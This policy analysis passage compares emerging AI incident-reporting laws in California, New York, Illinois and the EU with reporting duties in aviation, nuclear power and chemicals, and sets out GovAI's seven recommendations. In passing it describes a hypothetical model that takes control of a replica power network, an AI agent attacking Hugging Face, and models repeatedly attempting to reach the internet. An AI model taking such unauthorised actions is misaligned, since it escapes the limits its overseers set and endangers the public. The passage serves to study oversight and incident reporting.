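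Neither SB 53 nor the Illinois law specifically requires a company to keep the logs that show what an agent did, and this gap could defeat an investigation. SB 53 makes companies keep for five years any text they have redacted from their published documents. In Illinois, a large developer must keep the full audit report for as long as the model is deployed and five years after that, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If a company deletes its agent logs after 30 days and discovers an incident after 60, investigators may have no logs to examine.

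The yearly state reports will start in California in January 2027, in New York a year later and in Illinois in 2029. All three will describe incidents only in anonymized and aggregated form. New York's could be more useful, because the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also requires the office to include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models.

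Companies share some findings privately. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement among companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. The agreement covers flaws that could compromise a model's safety, attempts to break into or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The institute found it unclear how the companies use the agreement.

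The aftermath of the Hugging Face breach suggests that sharing information about incidents is useful. One public account of the breach prompted other developers to search their own records, and according to Matias and Zhang, they quickly identified similar incidents that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

### Where AI law asks for more

An aircraft maker sends its safety assessments to the FAA, and passengers never see them. A large AI developer in California must publish its safety framework, follow it, and publicly justify any material change within 30 days. Outsiders can then compare the company's conduct with its promises, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI.

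The state bans on misleading statements also protect the public directly, while the nuclear rule on complete and accurate information does not cover what a company tells the public.

The EU's definition of a serious incident is unusually broad in one respect, because it includes violations of fundamental rights as well as physical harm. Wei and Heim found that most reporting systems in the industries they studied do not accept reports of both.

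These duties are valuable, but they cannot replace reports of findings, because a company can publish a framework for what it will do if a test goes badly without disclosing that one has.

### A dangerous model on the shelf

Suppose that in March 2027 a large developer tests a new model on a replica of a power company's network. The previous model took control of the network in one of 20 attempts, and the new one does so in 15 of 20. The executives are alarmed and decide not to release it. The weights stay on the company's servers, and staff stop using the model.

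In the EU, the company may already have notified the Commission that the model would cross the compute threshold, but that notice would not describe what the model could do. A signatory of the Code owes a model report only when it puts a model on the market, so it would not owe one for a model it never released. If the result leads the company to revise the forecasts in its safety framework, the AI Office will receive the new version and might guess the reason. Otherwise, the AI Office would have to ask the company to learn about the result.

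California law does not treat the test result as a critical safety incident, and it requires no transparency report for a shelved model. The company would have to file an internal-use summary only if the test counted as internal use, which it could dispute. The law is slightly inconsistent here. In the text that AGORA reproduces, a catastrophic risk can come from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so stored weights can pose one, but the summaries cover only the risk from use.

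In California, officials have one other way to learn about the model. A safety employee who reasonably believed that the stored weights were so poorly guarded that they posed "a specific and substantial danger" to the public could tell the Attorney General or a federal authority, and the company could not lawfully retaliate. Officials would then hear about the model only if an employee were willing to report their employer.

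New York and Illinois would be in much the same position. New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, so it would not cover a model that the company had trained, tested and shelved entirely in California. From 2028 an Illinois auditor might read the test result, but the auditor's job is to check whether the company followed the rules, and the company's framework may have required it to shelve a dangerous model.

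No US federal law would require a report. The model did what the testers asked, so the test was neither a control incident nor a near miss under the October guidance. The AI Incident Reporting Act would probably require a report within seven days, but it is still a bill. South Korea might eventually see the result if its law covers models that stay inside a company. China and the United Kingdom would not require the company to tell anyone. Under the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, the company might share the finding with its competitors before any government heard of it.

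Suppose a chemical company tests a new solvent on pregnant rats, finds several times as many birth defects as with the solvent it already sells, and cancels the product. If the result is reportable, the company must get it to the EPA within 30 days. The duty has no exception for canceled products, and the EPA asks for little evidence of exposure when the effect is as grave as birth defects. A careful company would therefore report the result, even though it could argue that a canceled product will expose nobody and so poses no substantial risk.

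The EPA can use such a report even though the solvent will never reach a shop, because another company may be selling something similar. A report on the shelved AI model would be useful for the same reason. Competitors using similar methods might build an equally capable model within months, and one of them might release it. A government that knew in March could warn power companies to fix their networks first.

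Carnegie's Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in bad policies if they act early or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. A duty to report findings avoids much of this dilemma because it gives officials evidence without committing them to any particular rule.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

On 18 September 2026 GovAI published a policy brief by Zaheed Kara on the incident-reporting rules of the EU and the US states. It recommends that policymakers:

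1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses
2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
4. require more reliable agent attribution, meaning ways to establish whose agent did something
5. specify what data developers must preserve
6. encourage candid, early reports by piloting safe harbors, which protect companies that report from some legal consequences
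7. require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and make sure the whole industry learns the lessons

Most of these recommendations have a counterpart in the older industries, but the one on attribution addresses a newer problem. Investigators can usually identify an aircraft from its registration or wreckage, but Hugging Face knew for days that an AI agent had attacked it without knowing whose agent it was. Victims cannot warn the right developer until someone traces the agent to that developer.

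The recommendations also depend on one another. Independent investigators will learn little if the company has deleted its logs, and companies will describe near misses less openly if every report can lead to a penalty.

Even if governments adopted all seven, the developer of the shelved model might not have to tell anyone. The list concerns incidents and near misses, and a test in which the model followed its instructions is neither. A requirement to report that result would need a broader trigger, such as the one Arnold and Llerena propose, which includes signs of advanced capabilities.

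### Choices in designing a reporting system

Wei and Heim set out seven choices that anyone designing a reporting system has to make. California made them as follows:

| Choice | Options | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning from failures, or holding companies to account | Mostly learning |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, employees, users, victims and others; various agencies | Developers and the public, to Cal OES |
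| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety and security |
| How far the danger has developed | From a flaw in the system to actual harm | Mostly actual harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for developers |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What happens afterward | Sharing, publication, audit or regulatory action | Review, limited sharing and a yearly summary |

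California's choices don't fit together well. A system meant for learning needs many reports of small failures, but the state mostly asks for reports of the few failures that hurt people.

Wei and Heim suggest building separate systems for learning and accountability. An agency that does not regulate the industry can run the learning system, because people trust such agencies more and because regulators may not welcome reports that make them look bad. NIST, which receives reports through the new federal channel, would suit that role because it has no power to punish AI developers.

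Who has to report matters because people usually complain to whoever sold them the product. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had reported a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. A business that has built a chatbot on someone else's model will often hear of harm before the model's developer does, but the US state laws do not require that business to report anything.

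The evidence on voluntary reporting is mixed. NASA's aviation program has received more than two million reports since the 1970s. But only 23 of about 800 US railroads took part in a similar program that the Federal Railroad Administration set up and NASA also runs. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would suit AI, because developers compete fiercely and guard technical details, and the industry has almost no labor unions, which help run some of the Federal Aviation Administration's other voluntary programs.

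Mandatory rules can produce a steadier supply of reports. According to one estimate, manufacturers sent 90% of the reports in the US Food and Drug Administration's central database because the law required them to. Wei and Heim suggest that a mandate to report severe AI incidents could require a quick notice first and let the company add details later. They do not weigh the costs of such systems against the benefits, and they acknowledge that other policies might achieve the same goals better.

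### Objections to wider duties

A duty to report dangerous capabilities would need a way to decide which results are dangerous enough to report, and experts have not agreed on one. Vague wording would invite evasion. When US rules were unclear about which safety defects carmakers had to disclose, manufacturers gave misleading answers and denied that defects existed. One later recalled vehicles for problems it had denied were safety-related.

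But the chemical duty has no numerical threshold either, and it depends only on what the information reasonably supports. AI companies already have thresholds, because California requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they define dangerous capabilities. A law could require a report whenever a test result crosses the company's own threshold. Some companies would set their thresholds too high, but they would have to do so publicly, and officials could tighten the rule later. New York's office could consider such a rule itself from 1 January 2027, when the rulemaking power reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* takes effect.

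A wider reporting duty could also bury officials in trivial reports. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as events that cause harm, so an industry with ten harmful incidents a year could have up to 3,000 near misses. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring fast reports only for the most severe events and collecting the rest periodically. A developer could then use one quarterly table to summarize 200 blocked attempts by its models to reach the internet, and report separately on the one attempt that nobody could explain.

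Lawyers worry that a frank report gives the other side good evidence in a lawsuit. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Some companies respond to the threat of lawsuits by writing less down, which leaves investigators with less to work from. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, a proposal from an AI policy institute, suggests protecting companies from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting system. For voluntary systems, it also suggests that developers pay a deposit when they join and get it back gradually as long as they report in good faith.

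Complete immunity would be unfair to victims. DuPont's suppressed blood tests reached the EPA only because a farmer's lawyer obtained company documents. A narrower protection would keep the report out of court but leave the underlying logs, emails and witnesses available to anyone who sues.

Some findings are dangerous to write down. A full account of how a model helped design a nerve agent could help whoever stole it, and an agency that collected such accounts from every developer would attract spies. However, officials do not need instructions for making the weapon. A report could describe in general terms what help the model gave, how the company tested it and how well the weights are guarded, and a few cleared experts could see the rest at the company's office. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) similarly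 calls for "timely notification of actionable information to the right sets of actors". Some risk of a leak would remain, but the same information is already on the developer's servers, where a thief could look for it.

Reports are useless if nobody reads them, as the EPA's neglected notices showed. Arnold and Llerena warn that if information gets stuck in a state agency with little authority, reporting would carry most of its burden and bring little of its benefit. New York and Illinois partly address this by charging large developers for the cost of administering their laws. There are also few frontier developers, so a modest team could get to know each company's models. Splitting reports among many agencies would waste that advantage. In cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have created at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which overlap. A better model is the Coast Guard's single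 center, which takes reports of oil spills, railroad accidents and suspicious activity at sea and passes each one to the right agency.

The comparison with older industries may be misleading, because aircraft makers and nuclear plants need the government's permission to operate. A company that wants a certificate or license has a strong reason to keep its regulator informed. US AI developers need no such permission, so copying only the older industries' reporting duties might produce much less candor.

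This objection is largely right about aviation and nuclear power, but weaker for chemicals, where the duty to report a substantial risk does not depend on a license. However, DuPont's long silence shows how little a duty can achieve when a company does not expect to be caught. State data-breach laws are another test, because they cover ordinary businesses. Wei and Heim cite a study that found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumers' complaints of identity theft by about 10% on average, possibly because companies became more careful with their data.
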